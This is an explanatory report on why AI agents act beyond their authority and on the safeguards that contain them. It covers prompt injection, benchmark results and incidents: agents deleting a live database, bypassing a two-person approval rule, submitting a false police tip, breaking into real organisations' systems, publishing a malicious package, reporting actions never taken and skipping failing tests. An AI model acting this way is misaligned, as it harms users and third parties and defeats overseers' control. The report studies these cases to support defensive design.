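Recent results have made some observers optimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the Shade test, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which also supports this view. If models keep improving at this rate, successful attacks could become rare enough for most companies to accept, as they accept that employees occasionally fall for a fraudulent email.

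These zeros may not last. The browser result includes safeguards outside the model. In the Shade test, Fable 5.1 received only the requests that the hacking safeguard let through, so the attacks it faced may have been weaker. Gray Swan trained the original version of Shade against earlier Claude models, and an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Vachhani points out in *When Guardrails Fail* (2026) that developers originally designed language models to predict the next token, not to recognise trusted instructions. A model that receives all its input in a single stream always has to infer whose instructions it is processing, and an attacker can keep looking for text that it misclassifies. Better training makes such text harder to find, but nobody can show that none exists.

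People who accept this argument try to limit what a hijacked agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison warns against a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful injection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two without human approval, but requires a person to be involved if it has all three.

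Few products meet that standard by design. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 98 of the 100 commercial and publicly available agents assessed combined all three properties. The assessment also found that 38% completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond, and that 83% of vendors' claimed defences had no independent verification.

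Limits make an agent less useful, because people often want one that can read private data and communicate with others. Removing part of the trifecta also prevents only data theft, so an injected instruction might still cancel a booking. But a limit in ordinary software holds however persuasive the hostile text is, whereas attacks on a trained model can succeed more often as soon as attackers find a new method. The evidence therefore favours relying on training to prevent mistakes that a company can tolerate, and on hard limits to prevent those it can't. If the airline's refund tool can pay only the card used to buy the ticket, a hijacked agent may still issue a wrong refund, but it can't send the money to a stranger's account.

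## What has gone wrong when such systems acted in the world?

An agent can do something its user never allowed even when nobody is attacking it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted emails are only promotions, so a tester looking for damage would find none. The paper still counts the deletion as an out-of-authorization action, which is any action the user's instructions did not allow, whether or not it causes harm.

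Real incidents of this kind are hard to learn from because there was usually only one run, and the account comes from an annoyed user or the company that made the agent. A controlled test shows more clearly how often agents overstep, although under artificial conditions.

### How often do agents overstep in a controlled test?

Zhang and colleagues built such a test, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what counted as completing the task, and which actions went too far. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then reports the right fix.

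The researchers made another 242 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time, such as the setting or what was at stake. Language models wrote most of the material. Two people checked a sample of 35 tasks, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed.

Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep its limits. Most kinds of pressure are benign, such as a vague request, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Two kinds are malicious, including planted text with instructions to take the forbidden action. The software never blocks the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses forbidden proposals, but doesn't mention the limits unless asked.

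The team ran all 286 tasks with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 trajectories, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of them.

| Comparison | Trajectories with an out-of-authorization action (%) |
|---|---|
| Best and worst configurations | 10.5 and 26.6 |
| Malicious text and benign pressure, in matched tasks | 17.6 and 23.5 |
| High and low reasoning effort | 19.1 and 19.3 |
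| Overstepping does direct harm and does none, in matched tasks | 17.9 and 20.8 |
| Agent asked the user before finishing and did not | 14.0 and 21.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate and GLM 5.3 the highest, both at high effort and in the same harness. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the trajectories in which they completed the task, so completing it did not show that they had behaved well.

Models overstepped more under benign pressure than in response to hostile text, plausibly because developers train them to resist injected instructions, whereas a vague request looks like ordinary work. The hostile texts were also fixed in advance, and attackers who can revise their text succeed far more often. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary situations are a serious problem, without showing that attacks are minor.

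With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The agents did not become much more careful when overstepping would do direct harm, and the difference between 17.9% and 20.8% could be chance.

Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped less, even after controlling for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This association may not be causal, because agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to see. Asking might also prevent less overstepping with real users, since a busy person might approve a proposal that the simulated user always refuses. In 214 of the 313 trajectories where the agent both asked the user something and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping.

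To measure how much depends on chance, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If every run had the same 19.2% risk of an overstep, about 47% of the combinations of task and configuration would include at least one. The actual figure was 24.3%. If the average risk in these 30 tasks was the same as in the full set, agents that overstepped at least once on a task did so in about 2.4 of the three runs on average. Sampling affects some outcomes, but the situation and the model seem to matter more.

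The tests by Zhang and colleagues are useful for comparing how often agents exceed their authority under the same pressure, but they don't show how often this happens in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. However, every task in the tests came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, or from a variation on one, and most ordinary requests are probably much less likely to lead to this. The tests could also miss some failures, because the judge looked only for listed actions and runs lasted at most five minutes and 35 turns, too short for problems that develop over a long job.

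### What do users complain about?

Agents can also disappoint users in ways other than overstepping. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, their term for cases where an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect, and left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to solve a problem. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

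| Group | Share of reported failures (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0 | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8 | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3 | Reports actions it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7 | Takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8 | Sounds more certain than it should |
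| Exposure of information | 2.5 | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9 | Skips failing tests so that the check passes |

These shares describe what people post about. Fewer than 3% of the posts reported a failure, but this can't be used to estimate how many tasks fail, because most posts are about something else and few users post after each task. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a validation sample.

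The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. How often Reddit users reported a type of failure was unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it. The failures participants recalled on their own were no better an indication of how common each type was. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked beforehand to recall a failure.

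Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated an agent bypassing a security control as one of the most severe failures, but only 5 of 17 reported experiencing it. It may have happened to some of the other 12 without their noticing. So although user reports are good evidence of which kinds of failure exist, they can't reliably show how common the hidden ones are.

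### Finding the cause of a single incident

Several things can explain why an agent did something alarming. An unlucky sample may have sent it down an unusual path, or it may have lacked a piece of context. The user's permission may have been unclear, or somebody may have set up the system wrongly. The model may also tend to continue a task when it should stop.

Re-running the agent from the same point can help separate these causes. If sampling decided the outcome, many re-runs should end differently. If missing context was responsible, restoring it should change what the agent does. If the agent is disposed to press on, it should do so in run after run, even when the evidence against continuing gets stronger. For most incidents nobody has published re-runs, so the cause has to be judged from one record.

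### Two instructions that did not hold

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database that a founder's business depended on. The founder had ordered a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes what the agent wrote afterwards: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

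This confession is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion, as a likely continuation of a conversation in which something had clearly gone wrong. It does suggest that the agent's instructions were clear about permission, since a freeze rules out deleting a database. The set-up certainly contributed, because the agent had the access it needed to delete live data. If ordinary software had enforced the freeze, the command would have failed.

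Nobody appears to have published a re-run, so it is unknown whether sampling also played a part. The same agent in the same position might have deleted the database nine times out of ten or once in a thousand.

Access was also a factor in an incident with Amazon's Kiro agent the same year. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access rights. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access rights help explain how the agent was able to do this, but they don't explain why it did.

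The clearest case of lost context happened to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. In February 2026 she wrote on X that an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw had started deleting her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the context, and by her account this removed her instruction.

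That explanation fits how harnesses work and accounts for the difference between the two inboxes, but it is one user's diagnosis. A convincing test would be to run the agent on the large inbox several times, with and without the instruction in the shortened context. Yue did not report such a test.

### A keyboard and a permission setting

In September 2026 the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Muse, an agent from Meta, to sell a keyboard. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later found that he had chosen "Always" at a permission prompt, but he had thought Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer.

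Unclear permission explains this incident well. "Always" covered more in the software than Robb thought it did, and the agent acted within that wider permission. Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the permission prompt clearer. The product also had a fault in how it displayed the price.

Nobody seems to have re-run this case either, though a re-run would probably add less here than in the other cases. In another run, Muse might have turned down the $600 or waited for a better offer, but as long as the setting stayed the same, it could have accepted some offer without asking.

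### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, which includes "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

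Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was probably producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

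The evidence therefore suggests that the instructions had a gap and the set-up was faulty. A system that performs made-up tasks on random live websites will eventually reach a page where a made-up entry matters. The model's judgement was also poor, since a person with the same instructions would probably have left a murder inquiry alone. The model reached the page by chance, and chance may also have affected what it did there, but Anthropic does not appear to have published re-runs to test this.

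The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. For example, Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run its own commands, and completed the calculation. Persistence does not explain the false tip, because nothing was blocking the model.

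It does not explain some of the other form submissions either. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. These look like mistakes about the state of a website, and a better practice environment could have made them harmless.

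In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case resembling persistence, in which an internal model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. According to Mint, the model was researching public statistics and had trouble finding them. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patient records or passwords.

### When Claude models entered real systems

The best-documented incidents are four in which Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. They are also the only ones here with extensive published re-runs. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an error in the set-up gave it access.

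Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents. It treated them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. It also reported that the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it recognised a real target, and called this a possible sign of progress.

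On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Its researchers had taken the records of the first three incidents and let the models continue many times from important moments. Sometimes they changed the record first to see what would affect the outcome.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the fictional company's system. It then found a real company with almost the same name, attacked its website, downloaded user data and deleted an account. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise. The re-runs began just before the attack.

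| Change to the record | Any contact with the real company's system (%) | Attempts to change data, scan or get past a login (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 21 |
| More evidence that the company is real | 67 | 17 |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23 | 2 |
| Message to the model that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference. Information about permission made a large difference, so unclear permission explains much of this incident. None of the instructions had listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. But a careful tester would have asked, and the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the re-runs.

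Opus 4.7's answers also show that an agent's account of itself proves little. When the researchers asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that authorization, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

In a worse case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to register the address. It spent hundreds of steps looking for a number and even tried to find money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its passwords, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

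Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was simulated. It interpreted only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In one set of re-runs, the researchers made the evidence of real systems much stronger just before the model settled on its plan. The model then wrote 88% of the time, up from 11%, that the target might be real, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of the re-runs, about as often as before.

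A single unlucky sample cannot explain this, because the behaviour kept recurring. Missing information explains only part of it. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route when a line in the record plainly stated that the system was live on the public internet, but less clear information had little effect. Anthropic now describes the causes as biased reasoning and recklessness, which is close to what this section calls a disposition to press on.

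The model's own earlier steps strengthened this tendency. When the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of the re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction can therefore become much less effective after a few turns, even while it is still in the context.

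The third incident shows the effect of sampling most clearly. An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the test software shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into its neighbours' systems. Later it identified the name of a real company, labelled it out of bounds and stopped. This was the encouraging sign in the July report, but when researchers re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

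The original run may therefore have been lucky. Anthropic points out that a low chance of stopping at any one moment can still add up over a long run, if the moments are independent. With a 5.5% chance in every stretch of ten actions, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time:

$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$$

If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that has continued once may go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know how strongly they are correlated. Whatever the correlation, one good outcome was too little evidence that the newest model would behave better.

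The set-up also gave this model no way to abandon the task. In another set of re-runs, the instructions allowed it to end the task if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a command for ending the task, but it did not work. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times in all to abandon the task, and went on to break into another organisation's machine. Anthropic has not re-run this case.

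So the July explanation was incomplete. A sealed test environment would have prevented all of these break-ins, but the same set-up error led to different behaviour depending on the model and what it read. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The re-runs have weaknesses too. Most start in the middle of a record, where the model's context already contains its earlier bad behaviour, and that alone may make further bad behaviour more likely. Language models simulated many of the tool results and graded most of the outcomes. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has given METR access to the records for an independent review.

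### Why lists of incidents give no failure rate

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and it is tempting to count them and conclude that agents are becoming more or less dangerous. But the number of reports depends on much more than how often agents fail:

$$\text{reports} = \text{runs} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share noticed and reported}$$

Suppose a list contains 100 incidents with a product that has completed ten million runs. If the list includes one in ten failures, the product failed 1,000 times, or once in every 10,000 runs. If it includes one in a thousand, the product failed 100,000 times, or once in every 100 runs. Readers can't tell from the list which rate is right, and companies rarely publish the number of runs.

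Many failures go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact about the break-ins had not detected them. Anthropic did not find the false tip to the Philadelphia police until 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after it arrived.

Public lists also miss many incidents that become known. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two large collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. To see how much the collections overlap, they compared incidents with the word "agent" in the title. One collection had 20 and the other had 16, but only six were in both.

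Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the two collections were independent samples, the same method would give about 20 × 16 / 6 = 53 incidents of this kind, 30 of which appear in at least one collection. The true number is probably higher, because both collections rely on media reports and so tend to include the same famous cases.

The total also depends on what counts as an incident. Wang and colleagues include older chatbots, such as Microsoft's Bing, which told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him. METR counts only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intent, and had counted 44 by May 2026, according to Mint. Wang and colleagues' search also missed relevant cases. They checked 280 of the records it had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, checking the rest would raise the total from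 695 to more than 900.

Wang and colleagues found that the reports seldom state consistently which actions needed approval or how widely the agent could act. Without these details, nobody can tell whether an incident came from an unusual model or from an ordinary one with too much access. The reports also leave out most near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes models that exploited various errors in the set-up of the company's test environments without compromising any outside system. Such events rarely make the news, although they reveal a weakness as clearly as a break-in does.

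Even when a company has all its own records, the rate of harmful behaviour depends on which runs it includes in the total. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth incident, the company searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Yet when Opus 4.7 was one step away from the real company's website, it made contact in 69% of the re-runs. All these figures describe the same behaviour, but only the last is useful to somebody who is about to leave an agent in that position.

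A controlled test avoids this problem because the testers define a run and count every one. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran one fictional security scenario 122 times, this time with internet access on purpose. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The overall rate was about one unauthorised action for every six runs, although a single run could contain several. This rate applies only to agents working on that scenario.

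## Which measures make these systems more predictable?

Replit's agent could delete a live database because the freeze existed only as an instruction in its context. To prevent such surprises, operators can make an agent's runs more alike, for example with deterministic inference, votes over several samples or a fixed procedure. They can also let the runs differ but limit what a bad one can do, with checks, permissions and human approval. Most systems that take actions need some of both, because similar runs can all be wrong, and a check stops only the actions that somebody thought to rule out.

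### Voting over several samples

A simple way to reduce variation is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The software has to compare the parts that matter, such as the decision and the amount, because the wording will nearly always differ.

Suppose the model decides a refund claim correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

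$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If a model judges a claim correctly 80% of the time, taking the majority vote of five independent samples raises its accuracy to 94%. The chance that two decisions on the same claim disagree also falls, from 32% with single samples to 11% with five votes each. But if the model judges a harder claim correctly only 40% of the time, three votes lower its accuracy to 35% and five lower it to 32%, and with enough votes the system would be wrong nearly every time.

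Under good conditions, voting can remove almost all errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made no mistakes. A separate model call produced each move. The software kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other, and it discarded malformed replies, since a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

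$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a million, which is still too many for this puzzle. A lead of four leaves about one in 96 million, so the whole run would have a 99% chance of having no errors.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. The puzzle makes this easier because each call gets a complete and accurate description of the position. But a refund agent's context may contain last year's policy, and then every sample is generated from the same outdated information.

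In the earlier refund example, where the retriever sometimes found last year's policy, single runs were right 69% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five samples that share one set of documents raises this only to 71%, because the majority usually follows whichever policy the retriever found. If each sample runs its own search, the documents can differ too, and the majority is right 82% of the time.

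*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable solvers, gives the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated votes are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent votes. The shared documents in the refund example produce a correlation of 0.48, so five votes are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and adding more votes can't raise that above about 2.1.

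In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and drew 64 samples for each. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, so strong agreement did not show which answers to trust. These were weak models on very hard questions, and a current model's chance of being right should exceed 50% far more often on routine claims.

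Even a better model may repeat the same wrong answer across samples, which makes majority voting less effective. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which roughly offset the harm to voting. In 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, no vote that gave more weight to confident answers reliably beat a plain majority.

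Taking a vote across repeated runs gains almost nothing when the model is already very consistent. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for human voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and repeating the run did not reduce its errors.

Voting also has to finish before the agent acts. Five complete runs of a refund agent could send five refunds, so the software should collect each run's proposed action and carry out only the winning one.

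### Fixing the procedure

A harness can also take some choices away from the model. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested this on two synthetic tasks. In one, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. In the other, it classified ten contract clauses by keyword. Each task has four steps in a fixed order. Two small open-weight models ran each task 100 times in each set-up.

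The plain set-up let the model call its tools freely. A stricter one divided the task into fixed states, forced the model to call the single tool allowed in each state, checked the output and retried failures a limited number of times. The strictest also required the model to list its planned states and tools in a set format before the first tool call, and sent back any plan that did not match the procedure.

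Dhage's main measure is exact repeatability, the share of runs whose complete record matches the most common record.

| Task | Model | Free tool use | Fixed states and forced tools | With a checked plan as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contracts | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

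Fixed states and forced tools made one combination significantly more repeatable and two significantly less so. The checked plan brought repeatability to 1.00 in three of the four combinations. The exception was Qwen on the loan task, where it twice failed to call the required tool even after retries, although the paper's abstract gives 1.00 for all four.

The checked plan helped less than these figures suggest. In successful runs, the tools, their order and the final output were already almost identical in the looser set-ups. The differences were in the plan, which the model wrote in its own words, so "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another counted as a mismatch. Once the plan had to follow a set format, the harness logged a standardised version of it, so part of the gain comes from no longer counting differences in wording. Success rates were at least 97% in every set-up,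 which left little room for improvement.

The strictest set-up used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than free tool use. It made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower, perhaps because Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan.

Mandl and colleagues advise designers to check whether ordinary code would do before giving a procedure this rigid to a language model. If a refund always requires the same four steps, a program can call them in order and leave only the customer's letter to the model. The program may have to call the steps itself, because developers can no longer force some newer models to make a tool call. Work that can't follow a fixed order, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar error, needs another kind of control.

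### Checking the form of a tool call

A schema is a machine-readable description of the input a tool accepts, including which fields are required and each field's type and allowed values. The harness can use it to reject a refund call that has no booking number, or one that has "two hundred" where a number should be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends going further by limiting values and treating actions separately when their risks differ, such as drafting an email and sending it, or writing to a colleague and writing to an outsider.

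Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, distinguish malformed tool calls from calls that are valid but wrong for the task. They gave a very small model the same information about its tools either in prose or as schemas. Schemas reduced the malformed calls, but not the valid calls that were wrong. The model completed no tasks in any version of the test, so the result can't show how much schemas help a capable agent. The distinction still applies to capable agents, because a schema that limits refunds to €1,000 would allow a €420 refund to a customer who paid €240.

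### Letting runs vary and checking the result

Mandl and colleagues accept that runs will differ and instead control when a result takes effect. Inside a bounded region, the model can search, reason and revise freely, and all its output counts as a draft. A draft enters the official record only if it passes a check at the edge of the region. The operator sets the conditions for passing before the run, and the agent must have no way to change them, because a coding agent that can edit its own tests, for example, isn't really controlled by them.

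Suppose an airline has cancelled a flight for which a customer paid €240. The agent handles the claim but can't call the payment tool itself. It submits a proposal with a booking number, an amount and a destination for the money. An ordinary program then looks up the booking and approves the payment only if

- the airline cancelled the flight,
- the amount equals the price of the ticket,
- the money goes back to the card that paid for it, and
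- the airline has not already refunded the ticket.

| Run | What the agent proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | €240 to the original card | Paid |
| B | The same refund, after different searches and with a longer apology | Paid |
| C | €420, including a hotel bill from the customer's letter | Rejected |
| D | €240 to an account number in the letter | Rejected |

Each row is a separate attempt to handle the same claim. Runs A and B differ in ways that don't affect the payment, so the check treats them alike. If the customer writes twice and the agent handles the claim both times, the last condition stops the second payment. The check has to record each payment when approving it, or two simultaneous runs could both pass.

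The program must run before the payment tool does, because otherwise it would detect the error in run C only after the €420 had left the airline's account. Some systems, such as databases, can hold a group of changes as provisional and cancel them all if one fails. Outside services rarely offer this, so a designer has to prepare compensating steps, such as asking the customer to return the money, and those can fail. An email can't be undone once somebody has read it. Mandl and colleagues therefore make the timing and strictness of the check depend on whether the effect can be undone and how hard the result is to verify.

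| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Free work, then an automatic check | Spot checks or later review |
| Irreversible | Little freedom, and a strict check before the effect | A person approves, or no language model takes part |

Products set this boundary in different places. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes, so the main check comes at the end. Claude Code can stop individual actions before they run. If a second model gives the approval, its decisions can also vary from run to run.

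The design has not yet been tested in practice, and it protects only the properties on the list. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent adds a test for valid bank account numbers. Nobody has specified whether lowercase letters are allowed, so two versions that treat them differently both pass. In the refund example, a false cancellation entry in the airline's own records would get past all four conditions.

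### Verifying a plan before the agent acts

Checking actions one at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, with some changes made and no permitted way to finish. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan first. People and a language model translate a company's policy into logical rules. For each request, the model writes a plan with all its branches, and a theorem prover checks whether any path through the plan could break a rule. The model gets up to eight attempts to repair a faulty plan. A monitor also checks every tool call against the rules and blocks violations, since the model may depart from its plan.

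One illustrative rule requires a refund amount to come from the booking:

$$\forall c \in \text{Refund}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{Lookup}:\;\; c'.\text{result} \leadsto c.\text{amount} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{booking} = c.\text{booking}$$

Every refund call requires a lookup of the same booking, and the refund amount must depend on what that lookup returned. A schema can't express this rule because it describes a single call, not where the call's values came from.

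He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks simulate customer service, and those from the Toolathlon benchmark involve files, documents and a terminal. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Tasks | Model | Completed without Soteria (%) | Completed without Soteria and without a violation (%) | Completed with Soteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
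| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule on any task. This result was close to guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some faulty rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks.

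The large gains in customer service are more surprising, since one might expect a safeguard to hinder the work. Without a plan, Opus 4.6 often collected all the information for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human agent. When it had a plan that listed the next step, it completed the request.

On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer of the 43 tasks with Soteria. Opus 4.6 went from 13 to eight and Haiku 4.5 from seven to four, though these counts come from a single run of each task. Whether this is a loss depends on the rules. Some guard against real damage, such as deleting a database table, but others require the agent to read back every file it writes. A user who cares only about the finished file would prefer the agent without Soteria.

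Five repetitions of the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, give some idea of how Soteria affects consistency. With Soteria, the agent completed an average of 50.8% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and committed no violations in any repetition. Without safeguards, it completed an average of 35.2% without a violation, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and committed about 31 violations per repetition. AgentSpec, a simpler monitor that doesn't verify plans, averaged 48.0%, which is too close to Soteria's result to establish a difference in success. Soteria makes a new plan at every turn, which raises the cost of conversations. With Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

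Writing the rules took a few hours for each group of tasks, and even careful rules leave gaps. In one run without safeguards, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, apparently because the policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, and the run got full marks on the benchmark. Soteria would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown. But an agent would seem to satisfy the published cancellation rules if it made the upgrade, looked up the booking again, checked the flights and then cancelled.

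### Asking people for rules or approval

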